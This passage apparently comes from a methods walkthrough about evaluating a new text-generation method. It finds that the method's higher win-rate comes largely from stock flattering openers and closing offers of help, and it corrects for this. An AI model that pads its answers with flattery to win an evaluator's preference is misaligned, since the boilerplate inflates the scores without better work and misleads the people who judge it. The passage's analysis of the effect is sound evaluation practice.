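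The researcher then looks for the cause. In 44% of the new method's answers, compared with 5% of the existing method's, the first sentence praises the question and the last offers more help, in nearly identical words each time. When the three people compare fluency on the 150 pairs, they prefer the new method on 18, prefer the existing one on 16 and call the rest ties, so the lower perplexity does not reflect noticeably better writing.

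The researcher deletes the stock sentences from both methods' answers and runs the evaluation again. The new method's win-rate falls to 57% (53.1–60.9), which halves its original 14-point lead over an even split. Its perplexity rises to 9.9 (9.4–10.4), so it now passes the band test. Because the researcher chose this edit after seeing the results, the edited version needs to be tested on new prompts with new human labels before it replaces the existing method.
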